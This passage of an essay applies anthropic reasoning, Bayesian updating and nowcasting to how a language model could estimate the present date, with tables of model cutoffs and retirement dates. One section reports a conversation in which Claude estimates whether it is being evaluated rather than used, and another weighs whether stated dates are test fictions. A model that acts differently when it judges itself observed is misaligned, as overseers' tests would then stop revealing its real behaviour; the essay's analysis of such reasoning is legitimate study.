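The last column is the credence in the short history plus a quarter of the credence in the long one. If the cutoff was in mid-January 2026, the mean date is around the start of March 2027 under SSA and late May under SIA. Both are more than a year after the model's knowledge ends.

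The difference depends on steady use. If the number of calls instead halves every six months, the mean lags are 11.2 and 11.9 months. SIA weights each possible history by its number of calls, and the extra year and a half of service now adds fewer calls.

The two rules also give different results if the model learns that it is still in its first six months. Under SSA, its credence in the short history rises from 0.50 to 0.80. It becomes confident that its maker will soon retire it, although the date contains no information about the maker's plans. This is a small version of the Doomsday argument, which says we should expect humanity to end sooner than we thought because otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Under SIA, the credence rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the probability we started with.

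SIA has two problems when the number of observers or calls is very large or infinite. In the presumptuous philosopher problem, it makes someone nearly certain of an untested cosmological theory merely because the theory implies more observers. It also fails if the expected number of calls is infinite, because the weights then have no finite total. Neither problem is serious for a model whose service lasts months or a few years and whose probabilities are based on how long similar models lasted. SSA's strange prediction of early retirement, however, arises even in this modest example.

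In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), Lennart Ackermans says that most published positions on Sleeping Beauty favor 1/3, and he offers a new argument against Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she can't tell which day it is, and she gives each of the four combinations of day and coin result a credence of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "Tuesday and heads". The remaining three are equally likely, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Even if the four credences were unequal, her credence in heads would fall below 1/2 on waking, as long as it was 1/2 during the dream and she gave "Tuesday and heads" some positive credence.

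Similar steps lead the example model to the SIA figures. It starts with the two histories equally likely, and within each it treats all 24 months after release as equally likely to be the present. A call rules out the last 18 months of the short history. Six months of the short history and 24 of the long one remain, which gives credences of 0.20 and 0.80. But Beauty is there to dream on Tuesday however the coin lands, whereas a retired model isn't running in months without calls and so can't observe that nobody is calling. A defender of SSA could therefore refuse to include those months among the possible presents at the start.

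The case for 1/2 does not carry over neatly to the example model either. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the answer depends on whether rationality requires a person's beliefs to fit her earlier beliefs. If it does, 1/2 is the most plausible answer, and if it does not, the answer is 1/3. Beauty has a credence from Sunday that her later beliefs could be required to fit, but the example model carries no credence over from one call to the next.

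### Average error or total error

Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, trace the disagreement over Beauty to two ways of adding up errors. They apply the Brier score to a single proposition, so each error is one squared difference. Let p be Beauty's credence in heads. She holds it once if the coin lands heads, with an error of (1 − p)², and twice if it lands tails, with an error of p² each time.

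Her expected *total* error is ½(1 − p)² + ½(p² + p²). This is lowest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1/3, compared with 3/8 at p = 1/2. If we average the two errors in the tails world, her expected *average* error is ½(1 − p)² + ½p². That is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, compared with 5/18 at p = 1/3.

The same choice produces both of the example model's figures. Let q be the model's credence that the call is in the first six months, and suppose the model gets 1,000 matching calls a month. The expected average error is 0.625(1 − q)² + 0.375q², which is lowest at q = 0.625, the SSA figure. The expected total error is 6,000(1 − q)² + 9,000q², which is lowest at q = 0.40, the SIA figure. The expected total error is 3,600 at q = 0.40 and about 4,360 at q = 0.625.

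Kierland and Monton think both goals are permissible for Beauty, since she may care about all her opinions over time or only about the one she has now. If God made a duplicate of her after tails instead of waking her twice, they would favor the average, because reducing other people's errors is not her concern as a believer. Calls to a model fit neither case well, because they share all their weights but no memories, and many happen at once.

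It may be easier to ask what the developer wants, since training fixes one answer for every call with the same input. Kierland and Monton give a similar example in which Beauty and her possible duplicate each suffer pain in proportion to their error. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has an ethical reason to plan on 1/3. Likewise, a developer who wants the least total error across all users has reason to prefer SIA's 0.40 and its mean lag of 16.2 months.

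A developer who prefers averages may end up close to the same answer. *Sleeping Beauty*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, extends Kierland and Monton's result to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any measure of error on which people expect to do best by reporting their actual credences. The post also repeats the experiment with new coin tosses and averages over all the awakenings. The answer is 1/2 for one run and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. A company that releases many models is in a similar situation. If it has ten models, five that serve for 6 months and five for 24, and each receives 1,000 matching calls a month, then 60,000 of the 150,000 calls, or 40 percent, fall in a model's first six months.

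### Which calls belong in the reference class

Another difficulty with SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class. Suppose that in the long history, developers add the date to half of all calls from the seventh month after release onward, and that the example model gets a call with no date. If its reference class contains only calls without a date, SSA gives a 70 percent chance that the present is in the first six months. If the class contains every call to the model, the lack of a date becomes evidence for the short history, in which no call has one, and the chance rises to 77 percent. The model has the same evidence in both cases, and SSA by itself does not determine which class is right. SIA gives 57 percent with either class, because it weights each history by the number of calls without a date.

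Ackermans finds a more extreme result with a rule from Schwarz that averages accuracy over all the occasions on which Beauty next updates her beliefs. Suppose that after tails the researchers wake her on a million days in a row and tell her the date on all but the first two. When she doesn't know the date, the other awakenings should hardly matter to her. But averaging over all of them gives so little weight to the first two that her credence in heads is about 0.999998. Averaging only over awakenings that she cannot tell apart brings it back to 1/2.

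That suggests a narrow class for the example model, containing only the calls in which its weights receive exactly the same input. The accuracy argument supports this too. Calls to other models don't count, because this model's answers can't affect their accuracy. Calls to unfinished versions during training don't count either, because their weights were different, but test calls to the finished model do. This narrow class removes most of the freedom in SSA, but it makes the numbers harder to estimate, because nobody publishes how often a particular prompt comes up.

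*Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically* (Phelps, 2026) includes a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.7 faced this problem. Phelps asked how likely it was that the conversation was part of an evaluation and not ordinary use, and Claude answered about 0.35. Phelps then asked what a naive use of SIA would imply. Claude guessed that evaluators send 1,000 to 100,000 prompts of this kind a year and ordinary users send 10 to 100. It took the ratio to be about 1,000 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.999. It then narrowed the reference class to prompts that also include a detailed personal context like the one in its input, which evaluators would rarely bother to invent. This lowered the estimate to between 0.45 and 0.55, and Claude settled on 0.45.

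Claude was right to narrow the class, since SIA counts only observers with the same evidence. Its numbers are much less convincing. By its own guesses, the ratio could be as low as 10 to 1, which would give 0.91, and it had no counts for the narrower class, only a judgment that the two kinds of prompt were closer to equal in number. Phelps takes the move from 0.35 to 0.45 as a model finding a flaw in its own reasoning, but the prompt had invited Claude to say that 0.35 was overconfident or underconfident, so the wording may have caused some of the change.

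## Updating on clues about the date

Counting calls under SSA or SIA gives the example model a prior for each month. Most inputs also contain a clue about the date, such as a version number in an error message. Bayes' rule worked easily for the clerk's rattling parcel because its contents stayed the same while she shook it. The present moment keeps changing, which causes problems for conditionalization even before any clue arrives.

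### Why conditionalization struggles with "now"

Conditionalization never restores a possibility that has been ruled out, so someone who is certain of a claim must stay certain of it forever. That is harmless for "the Berlin Wall came down in 1989", but not for claims about the present. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, gives the example of someone watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00, and the rule requires her to be just as certain of this a minute later, when the clock shows 9:01. Similarly, a person who is certain on January 31 that it is January gives "it is February" a credence of zero, so using Bayes' rule to update on that claim the next morning would require dividing by zero.

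Problems with updating also affect computers. Halpern argues in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that they arise in any system whose members do not know exactly what time it is or do not share a clock, and in cases of forgetting.

In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), Frank Arntzenius describes a prisoner who gradually loses track of time. A fair coin determines whether he will die in the morning. He has no clock or window, but he knows that it is 6 p.m. when his evening in the cell begins. At midnight a guard will switch off the light for one result of the toss and leave it on for the other. Suppose the light stays on if he is going to die. At 6 p.m. his credence that he will die is 1/2. By 11:30 he is no longer sure of the time and gives, say, a 20 percent chance that midnight has passed. The light is still on. It would certainly be on if he is going to die, and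 it would be on with probability 0.8 if he is going to live. His credence that he will die therefore rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 percent.

He could have predicted this rise at six. According to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, if you expect to have a certain credence later, and nothing like a blow to the head will happen in between, you should have it now. Yet it would be absurd for the prisoner to become more pessimistic at six just because he will be at 11:30, and his reasoning at 11:30 seems fine too. Between six and 11:30, he lost track of the time. At six he could rule out that midnight had passed, but by 11:30 he no longer could, and conditionalization can't reopen a possibility that has been ruled out.

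In a variant named after John Collins, the prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and gives each a 50 percent chance of being right. When they read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is on, he can rule out one of four equally likely possibilities, that the later clock is right and he will live, so his credence in death rises to 2/3. Ordinary conditionalization is enough here because which clock is right is a fact about the world.

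Meacham thinks most human uncertainty about the time is of this kind. He last looked at a clock at 6:00, and while writing his paper he wonders whether it is 7:00 or 7:05. Either 60 or 65 minutes passed between looking at the clock and typing his current sentence. These are two different possible worlds, and each has only one moment that could be his present. A language model that receives only the question "What is the date?" has no earlier clock reading to count from.

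### Repairing the rule

Schwarz (2012), in *Changing minds in a changing world*, adds a step to conditionalization. Before taking in new evidence, a person moves all her beliefs forward to the next point at which information arrives. A post on his blog, *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, gives the rule as a formula:

P₂(A) = P₁(+A | +E)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the old and new credences, E is the new evidence, and +A means that A will be true when information next arrives. Someone who goes to bed on January 31 is certain that it will be February when she next looks at her calendar, so in the morning she is certain that it *is* February, without having to conditionalize on something she had ruled out.

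In another post, *Belief update*, Schwarz argues that the earlier beliefs should determine how far forward the beliefs move, not a later feeling of how much time has passed. His example is a patient about to go into a coma, who is 90 percent confident that the doctors will wake him after a week and 10 percent confident that they will wake him after a day. He also knows that on waking he will feel as if only a day or two has passed, however long it has been. He should therefore ignore the feeling and stay 90 percent confident of a week. If he instead used the feeling to decide how far to shift, with 90 percent for a day and 1 percent for a week, a week would get a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a day would get 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. He would end up about 91 percent confident that he had slept for a day.

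It is easy to make the same mistake with a language model. Its weights may bias it toward a date close to the end of its training text, but that bias is the same however much time has passed since then, so it is no evidence of how much has passed. A model would do better to rely on how long earlier models remained in use.

However, Schwarz's rule needs a previous state of belief and a single next point. For a fresh call, the only candidate for the previous state is the end of training, and thousands of separate calls directly follow it. The rule does not determine how to divide credence among them.

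Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, keeps conditionalization but first replaces the word "now". In his example, Olga wakes to a clock blinking 6 a.m. It must have reset during the night, but she is certain it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again it is blinking 2 p.m. She cannot work out how confident to be that it is afternoon by conditionalizing on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because at her first awakening she was certain that this was false. But as she drifts off, she can ask how likely it is to be afternoon the second time she wakes if the clock then reads 2 p.m. Her answer should also be her credence that it is afternoon when she wakes and sees 2 p.m.

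This works because "the second time Olga wakes" picks out one moment, and she is certain when that moment is present. Titelbaum restricts conditionalization to cases where the person loses no certainties. A further principle then extends the results to sentences containing "now", provided that she always has a description like this for the present moment. A long and unusual call may provide one, but a call that contains only "What is the date?" does not. Beauty also lacks one when she wakes, so Titelbaum needs an additional strategy for her.

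Meacham's own proposal starts from hypothetical priors, the credences a person ought to have if she had no evidence at all. These priors never change, and at each moment she returns to them, sets to zero whatever her present evidence rules out, and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. If she was certain yesterday that it was January, she can still conclude today that it is February, because the calculation doesn't use yesterday's credences.

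A reasoner who rules out a possible present can rescale her remaining credences in two ways. Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely and each contains two possible presents, so each present has a credence of 1/4. Her evidence then rules out one of the presents in A. Centered conditionalization rescales the remaining three together, so each gets 1/3 and world A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Meacham's compartmentalized conditionalization updates the credences in the worlds first. Both worlds are still possible, so both stay at 1/2. The remaining present in A gets all of A's 1/2, and the two in B keep 1/4 each.

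Meacham's main argument for compartments is about continuity. When the clock turns from 9:00 to 9:01, a new set of possible presents replaces the old one. Centered conditionalization doesn't connect the new set's priors to the old set's, so a person's credence in an unrelated fact about the world could jump merely because a minute had passed. Requiring successive moments to have matching priors would prevent this, but Meacham prefers a rule that mostly does without that requirement.

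His rule also avoids SSA's strange prediction of early retirement. If the example model learns that it is still in its first six months, its credence in the short history stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.80.

The rule does badly, though, when many calls share an input. Suppose two histories are equally likely. In the first, a library's makers release version 5, and 900 users send the example model exactly "Is version 5 stable?" In the second, version 5 is never released, but one user sends the same words by mistake. Each history contains a matching call, so the compartmentalized rule leaves the model only 50 percent confident that version 5 exists. Centered conditionalization, with a prior that weights every call equally, gives 900/901. The 50 percent answer would serve 900 users badly in the first history to spare one user in the second. SSA also gives 50 percent if its reference class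 contains only calls with identical inputs, while SIA gives 900/901.

Meacham can reply that such cases hardly matter for people. As far as he can tell, no two waking moments of his life are indistinguishable, so worlds with several possible presents are unusual for him, though they are normal for a popular language model.

The remaining repair, and the simplest, is to condition a fixed initial prior on all of the present evidence, without compartments. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that most philosophers seem to hold a view of this general kind, on which rational beliefs fit the present evidence and past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. He finds this very implausible. If evidence means present sensory input, he argues, a person would have to give up most of her beliefs about her surroundings whenever she closed her eyes. He complains that defenders of the view rarely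 explain what else they mean by evidence.

The objection is much weaker for a model that starts each call afresh. The model's general knowledge is in its weights, which can serve as the fixed prior, and all its other evidence is in the input. A LessWrong post, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, argues that even human belief change is ordinary conditionalization if we treat each moment of a person as a separate agent who learns from the ones before. This view is contentious as an account of people, but it describes a model's calls almost literally. Conditioning an initial prior on the whole input therefore fits the example model best.

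Under SIA, the mere fact that a call is happening now favors the longer of two service histories. Builes (2020) argues in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* that anyone who judges beliefs moment by moment should also hold that purely indexical information is never evidence about non-indexical matters, which would rule out this inference. A developer who wants to minimize total error still has a practical reason to give the longer history extra weight in the prior.

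Schwarz's shift is still useful within a conversation. Chat software typically resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the model can condition on all of them at once. But it has to read each "now" as of the time someone wrote it. If a user writes "it's Sunday" in the first message and later mentions being back at work, the first message shows that it was Sunday when the user sent it, and the later one suggests that it no longer is.

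### Working with clues

A model can use a clue by multiplying its prior for each period by the probability that a call in that period would contain the clue, then rescaling the results to sum to 100 percent. Suppose the example model gives credences of 50, 35 and 15 percent to three half-years. A user pastes an error message that mentions version 9 of a library, and the newest version in the training text is 7. The likelihoods below are invented.

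| Period | Prior | Likelihood of "version 9" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 11% |
| January–June 2027 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 48% |
| July–December 2027 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 41% |

The most likely period has moved from late 2026 to early 2027. A model could base likelihoods like these on its training text, which may show how often the library's makers released earlier versions. Version numbers give a poor upper limit on the date, because many people keep using old software for years.

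A file's timestamp gives a firmer lower limit on the date, provided that the computer's clock was right. Suppose that users last saved half of the files they upload in the month of the call, a quarter in the month before, an eighth in the month before that, and so on. A single file from February 2027 then rules out January, and it favors February over March by 2 to 1 and over April by 4 to 1. If a user uploads ten files and the newest is from February, they are much stronger evidence against March, provided that the files are independent of each other, since only 1 in 1,024 March calls with ten files would have none from March. But if the files all come from a project that the user abandoned in February, they are hardly better evidence than one file. Timestamps can also be wrong. For example, a device that has lost its settings may date files January 1, 1970, the point from which many computers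 count time.

The same caution applies to a date in the system prompt and a date from a clock tool. If both come from one server, their agreement is no additional evidence that the server's date is correct.

Some clues indicate the time of year but not the year. "Happy New Year" is strong evidence for early January over June, but it barely helps to distinguish January 2027 from January 2028. A reference to a scheduled event can establish an earliest date. If a user discusses the result of the 2026 World Cup final, the conversation is almost certainly taking place after the final, and the schedule in the model's training text gives the date of that match.

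### Whether a stated date is genuine

A stated date is usually the strongest clue, but it may be fictional. A developer may be running a test, or a user may be writing a story. Suppose that 5 percent of stated dates are fictional and that these fall evenly over 240 months, or 20 years. The example model's system prompt gives a date in March 2027, and on the model's prior a true date falls in that month with probability 0.05. A genuine date of March 2027 then has probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and a fictional one has probability 0.05 × 1/240, or about 0.00021. The probability that the date is genuine is

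0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.00021) ≈ 0.996

Suppose the model assumes no lag. It places the present around January 2026, when its training text ends, and gives March 2027 a probability of only 0.0001. A genuine date then has probability 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095, the fictional alternative is as likely as before, and the probability that the date is genuine falls to about 0.31. The model would conclude that a true date was probably fictional, which may help to explain why some of Google's Gemini models have rejected true dates. The error is entirely in the prior for the month, since the model would apply Bayes' rule correctly and correctly estimate how often people make up dates. With these figures, fiction is the more likely explanation whenever that prior is below about 1 in 4,560.

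The share of fictional dates matters much less. If half of all stated dates were fictional, which might be realistic for dates that users type during role-play, a model with the sensible prior of 0.05 would still be 92 percent confident that the date was genuine. The distribution of fictional dates matters somewhat more. Testers might well choose dates soon after a model's release. If 95 percent of stated dates were genuine, and fictional dates fell in March 2027 as often as true ones do, the particular date would be no evidence either way, and the probability that it was genuine would stay at 95 percent.

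Further clues can correct a bad prior. Suppose the input also contains a file dated March 2027, and that such a file is 20 times as likely if the stated date is genuine. The model that assumed no lag would raise its probability that the date is genuine from 31 to 90 percent. But someone who invents a date for a test may also alter the timestamps to match. The more likely the model considers this, the closer the ratio of 20 gets to 1. If it assumes that every test is perfectly consistent, no file can change its estimate.

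A model can safely reject a stated date from before its training cutoff. If the example model's prompt gives the date as March 2024, that date must be fictional or mistaken, because the model had not finished training by then.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Suppose that a user mentions a country's new prime minister, and the example model has no record of any such person. The model might infer that the user must be wrong, because the training text would have covered a change of prime minister. *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg, 2011) examines inferences of this form, which are often sound. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg points out that if he hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But a friend of his used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. It had in fact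 fallen sharply, but the decline had received relatively little news coverage.

Goldberg gives five conditions that together make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided it is true and not just by luck. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates them with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because she has seen nothing about it in the news. The table applies the conditions to a language model and a major public event.

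| Condition | What it requires | Event well before the effective cutoff | Event after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone tends to report such events | Met | Met |
| Reliable coverage | That source reliably finds out and publishes | Met | Met |
| Sufficient interval | The news has had time to come out and arrive | Met | Not met, because collection stopped first |
| Silence | No report has arrived | Met if the event did not happen | Met whether or not it happened |
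| Receptivity | Any report would have arrived | Met | Not met |

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) conclude in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when such conditions hold. If a source provides evidence of nearly all events of some kind, having no good evidence of such an event is good evidence that it did not happen.

Bayes' rule makes the strength of the inference exact. Let p be the prior probability of an event and h the probability that the training text would contain it if it had happened. If the text does not contain it, the probability that it happened is

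p(1 − h) / (1 − ph)

Suppose the prior probability that a well-known company changed its chief executive in a certain period is 10 percent. If the period is well before the effective cutoff, h might be 0.98, and the probability of a change falls to 0.2 percent. For the last few weeks before the training cutoff, when most of what people will eventually write about them is still missing, h might be 0.4, and the probability falls only to about 6 percent. After the training cutoff, h is zero and the probability stays at 10 percent. Similarly, the prisoner's light is on before midnight whether he will live or die, so it is evidence only to the extent that midnight may have passed.

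(Announcements of future events are an exception. If a company said in December 2025 that its chief executive would leave in March, the training text may contain this. But the lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence than the lack of a report.)

The value of h also depends on the subject. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives the example of a video arguing for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. He could not dismiss the new date by assuming he would have heard about it, because the media might never report a change of expert opinion on such a topic. For a language model, h can be low for developments in an obscure subject even if they happened years before the cutoff.

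Levy also stresses that this kind of support depends on whether the sources are actually reliable, and that people can wrongly think they have it. Good and bad cases may look the same to the person reasoning. The example model can't tell them apart from its training text, which is identical whether the company's chief executive stayed in the job or left in April 2026.

If a major event is missing from a model's training text, the model can conclude that the event probably did not happen *before the effective cutoff*. The event may have happened later, or the user may have made a mistake or invented it. Suppose that a user asks about a merger of two large airlines. Of all the airline mergers that users mention, say that 70 percent happened before the effective cutoff, 25 percent happened later and 5 percent are not real. The model would fail to recognize 1 percent of the first group and all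 of the other two. An unfamiliar merger then has an 81 percent probability of being real and recent, a 16 percent probability of not being real, and a 2 percent probability of being real and older. A model that assumes almost no lag might put the share of recent mergers at 0.1 percent and the share of older ones at 94.9 percent. It would then assign an 83 percent probability to an unfamiliar merger not being real.

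## Estimating the present from late and incomplete data

A model that assumes almost no lag will reject true dates and real mergers even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. It needs a realistic estimate of the lag before it looks at any clue. Economists and epidemiologists have a similar problem, because the newest part of their data is always the least complete. They address it with nowcasting, which means estimating the present from data that arrive late, incomplete or subject to revision.

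### Economic growth

The US government first publishes growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, about a month after each quarter ends. Central banks can't wait that long to judge how the economy is doing. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) shows how to estimate growth in the current quarter from about 200 monthly data series, published in 35 releases a month.

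These releases cover different periods. A survey published in March covers March, while the industrial production figure published that month covers February. In a table with one row per month, some columns therefore end earlier than others, which Giannone and colleagues call a "jagged edge". Older entries also change as agencies correct their first figures. The data set as it stood on a given day is called a vintage, and a fair test of a nowcast has to use the vintage forecasters had at the time, not the corrected figures.

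There are too few past quarters to estimate a separate effect on GDP for each of 200 series. But most of the series rise and fall together, so the method assumes a few hidden common factors drive them. It first estimates how each series responds to the factors, using only months for which every series has a figure. It then estimates the factors up to the present month from whatever figures are available, and predicts GDP growth from the factors alone.

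The second step uses a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for updating an estimate as noisy data arrive. In a simplified version with one factor, let m be the current estimate and P its variance, a measure of uncertainty. A new figure y has noise with variance ψ. The updated estimate is

m + K(y − m), where K = P / (P + ψ)

Suppose the current estimate m is 2.0 with a variance of 1, and a survey with a noise variance of 3 points to 1.0. The survey's weight K is then 1/4, so the estimate falls to 1.75 and its variance to 0.75. Giannone and colleagues set the noise variance ψ to infinity for a figure that has not come out yet. K is then zero, so the filter relies on a forecast from the factors' past behavior instead of treating the missing figure as zero. Revisions aside, each release adds information, so the expected error of the nowcast should shrink as the quarter goes on.

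The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run a nowcast of this kind since April 2016, with one long interruption. When it relaunched the series, the New York Fed (2023) promised an update every Friday. The estimate changes when a release differs from the model's forecast. In the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for April 5, one series from that morning's jobs report came in at 196,000, compared with a forecast of 61,500. Each extra thousand added 0.000168 percentage points to estimated growth, so the surprise of 134,500 added 0.023 points. Revisions to older data added another 0.064 points, almost three times as much. Seven weeks later, the New York Fed cut its second-quarter estimate by 0.4 points, to 1.4 percent, and reported that weak figures for durable goods accounted for most of the cut.

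Frequent updates do not guarantee accuracy. On April 5, 2019, the estimate for the first quarter was 1.4 percent, but the government's first official figure, three weeks later, was 3.2 percent. The pandemic caused a more serious problem because many of the input series fluctuated so much that the bank could no longer estimate the model properly (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023, *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*). The bank stopped publishing the nowcast in September 2021 and took two years to bring it back in a sturdier form. The bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, evaluates how the new version would have done during the pandemic, but that is an easier test than a live one because the designers already knew what had gone wrong.

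### Late reports in an epidemic

Epidemiologists often use a simpler correction. Let N be the number of people who fell ill in a particular week, and let F(a) be the fraction of such cases that reach the health agency within a weeks. After a weeks, the agency should expect to have about N × F(a) reports. If it actually has n, then

N ≈ n / F(a)

The true count is roughly the observed count divided by the fraction that normally arrives by that age. The figures below are invented.

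| Weeks since illness began | Reports so far | Fraction normally in by then | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 190 | 0.95 | 200 |
| 3 | 204 | 0.85 | 240 |
| 2 | 174 | 0.60 | 290 |
| 1 | 84 | 0.24 | 350 |

In the raw reports, the epidemic seems to have peaked three weeks ago and to be falling fast, but the corrected data show it growing by about 20 percent a week.

The agency has to learn F from older weeks, for which nearly all reports are in. Recent weeks would mislead it because their slow reports have not arrived, a problem statisticians call truncation. For example, every known case from last week has a delay of a week or less.

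The estimate is least certain for the newest week. If cases arrive independently of each other, the estimate's standard deviation is about √(N(1 − F)/F), which is 33 cases for the newest week in the table and 3 for the oldest. An error in F can throw the estimate off by more. For example, if a holiday slows reporting so that only 16 percent of the newest cases arrive within a week, the agency would have 56 reports, divide by 0.24 as usual and estimate 233 cases instead of 350. It would then wrongly conclude that the epidemic had begun to shrink.

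The correction also fails for a week about which no report could have arrived yet, because n and F are both zero and n/F is undefined. The agency can only forecast such a week from earlier ones, as the Kalman filter does for a missing figure. Similarly, a language model can only forecast events after its training cutoff from earlier data.

### Thin coverage before the cutoff

Training text is incomplete in much the same way as epidemic data, because some of it arrives late. People keep writing about a month for years afterward, in annual reports, court rulings, research papers, histories and forum answers. A collection that stops in January 2026 therefore contains much of what people will ever write about January 2024 but little of what they will write about December 2025.

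Suppose that 8 percent of the texts people will eventually write about a month exist one month later, 35 percent after seven months, 50 percent after a year and 70 percent after two years. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary by subject, since most writing about a football match appears within days. Suppose also that the eventual total is the same for every month, and that the example model can reliably answer questions about a month only if its training text included at least 35 percent of that total. Its knowledge would then seem to end in June 2025, seven months before its training cutoff. This is one reason a measured effective cutoff can be earlier than the official one.

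If the example model treated this thinning as the end of its training text, it would place its cutoff seven months too early. The epidemic formula can correct this error if the model solves for the age of the text instead of the number of cases. The health agency can solve for cases because it knows today's date and therefore how old each week's reports are, but the model's cutoff is unknown. If January 2025 has half the usual coverage, the curve above gives an age of 12 months, which puts the cutoff in January 2026.

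A developer can count the training texts about each month. The model can't, but its accuracy on questions about each month could serve as a rough substitute. The calculation's weak point is that it assumes every month eventually gets the same amount of text. If people wrote unusually little about January 2025 because little happened, the calculation would put the cutoff too early.

Training text about the last months before the cutoff is also less accurate, because early reports, like early economic data, are based on incomplete information and revised later. The first reports of an accident may give the wrong death toll or cause, and training text that ends a week later may not include the correction.

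The gap between a model's reliable knowledge cutoff and its training cutoff gives an indirect measure of how large the effect is in real models. Anthropic lists a reliable cutoff of May 2025 and a training cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, a gap of three months. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a marketing blog's compilation of makers' documentation, shows gaps of two months for Claude Opus 4.1 and six for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap has disappeared for newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both dates, and the two dates also coincide for Fable 5 and Opus 5.

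Taken literally, this would mean that the newest models lose less than a month to thin coverage. Perhaps developers now collect recent text more thoroughly or repeat it more often in training, or perhaps Anthropic has changed what it counts as reliable. Either way, a seven-month correction is large compared with these gaps.

A direct measurement would be better evidence. Someone could count the texts that discuss one fixed month, such as June 2020, in each of several web crawls from successive years. The counts would show the growth curve without depending on a maker's idea of reliability.

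### Release and retirement dates

The rest of the lag depends on how long makers take to release a model and how long they keep it in service. The retirement dates in the table below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list. Most of the other dates for recent models come from the two companies' specification pages, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The blog's compilation supplies the cutoffs for Opus 4.1, Google's model and OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and several older release dates. It wrongly gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a training cutoff of January 2026, while Anthropic gives August 2025, so the table omits that model.

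OpenAI and Google publish a single knowledge cutoff, which we use here as the training cutoff. We give the gaps in whole months and assume the middle of the month where the maker gives no day.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Retirement from the API | Cutoff to release | Release to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Jun 1, 2024 | Apr 14, 2025 | Jan 14, 2027 (planned) | 10 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mar 2025 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 5 | 12 |
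| GPT-5 | Sep 30, 2024 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 (planned) | 10 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jul 2025 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 30, 2024 | Nov 12, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 (planned) | 13 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 | Nov 24, 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 (planned) | 3 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Aug 2025 | Feb 5, 2026 | Not before Feb 5, 2027 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 31, 2025 | Mar 5, 2026 | None announced | 6 | – |
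| GPT-5.5 | Dec 1, 2025 | Apr 24, 2026 | None announced | 5 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | May 19, 2026 | – | 16 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | Jun 9, 2026 | Not before Jun 9, 2027 | 5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feb 16, 2026 | Jul 9, 2026 | None announced | 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Jul 24, 2026 | Not before Jul 24, 2027 | 2 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Jun 2026 | Sep 1, 2026 | Not before Sep 1, 2027 | 3 | – |
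| GPT-6 Astra | Apr 30, 2026 | Sep 3, 2026 | None announced | 4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | Not before Sep 22, 2027 | 3 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Oct 2026 | Not before Oct 7, 2027 | 4 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Jun 2026 | Nov 2026 | Not before Nov 9, 2027 | 5 | – |

The median time from cutoff to release is 5 months and the mean is 6. Only three OpenAI models from 2025 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were released more than 6 months after their cutoffs. According to the compilation, Google lists a January 2025 cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 14 months later. A newer model therefore may not have a later cutoff, and an average over all makers can be far off for one of them.

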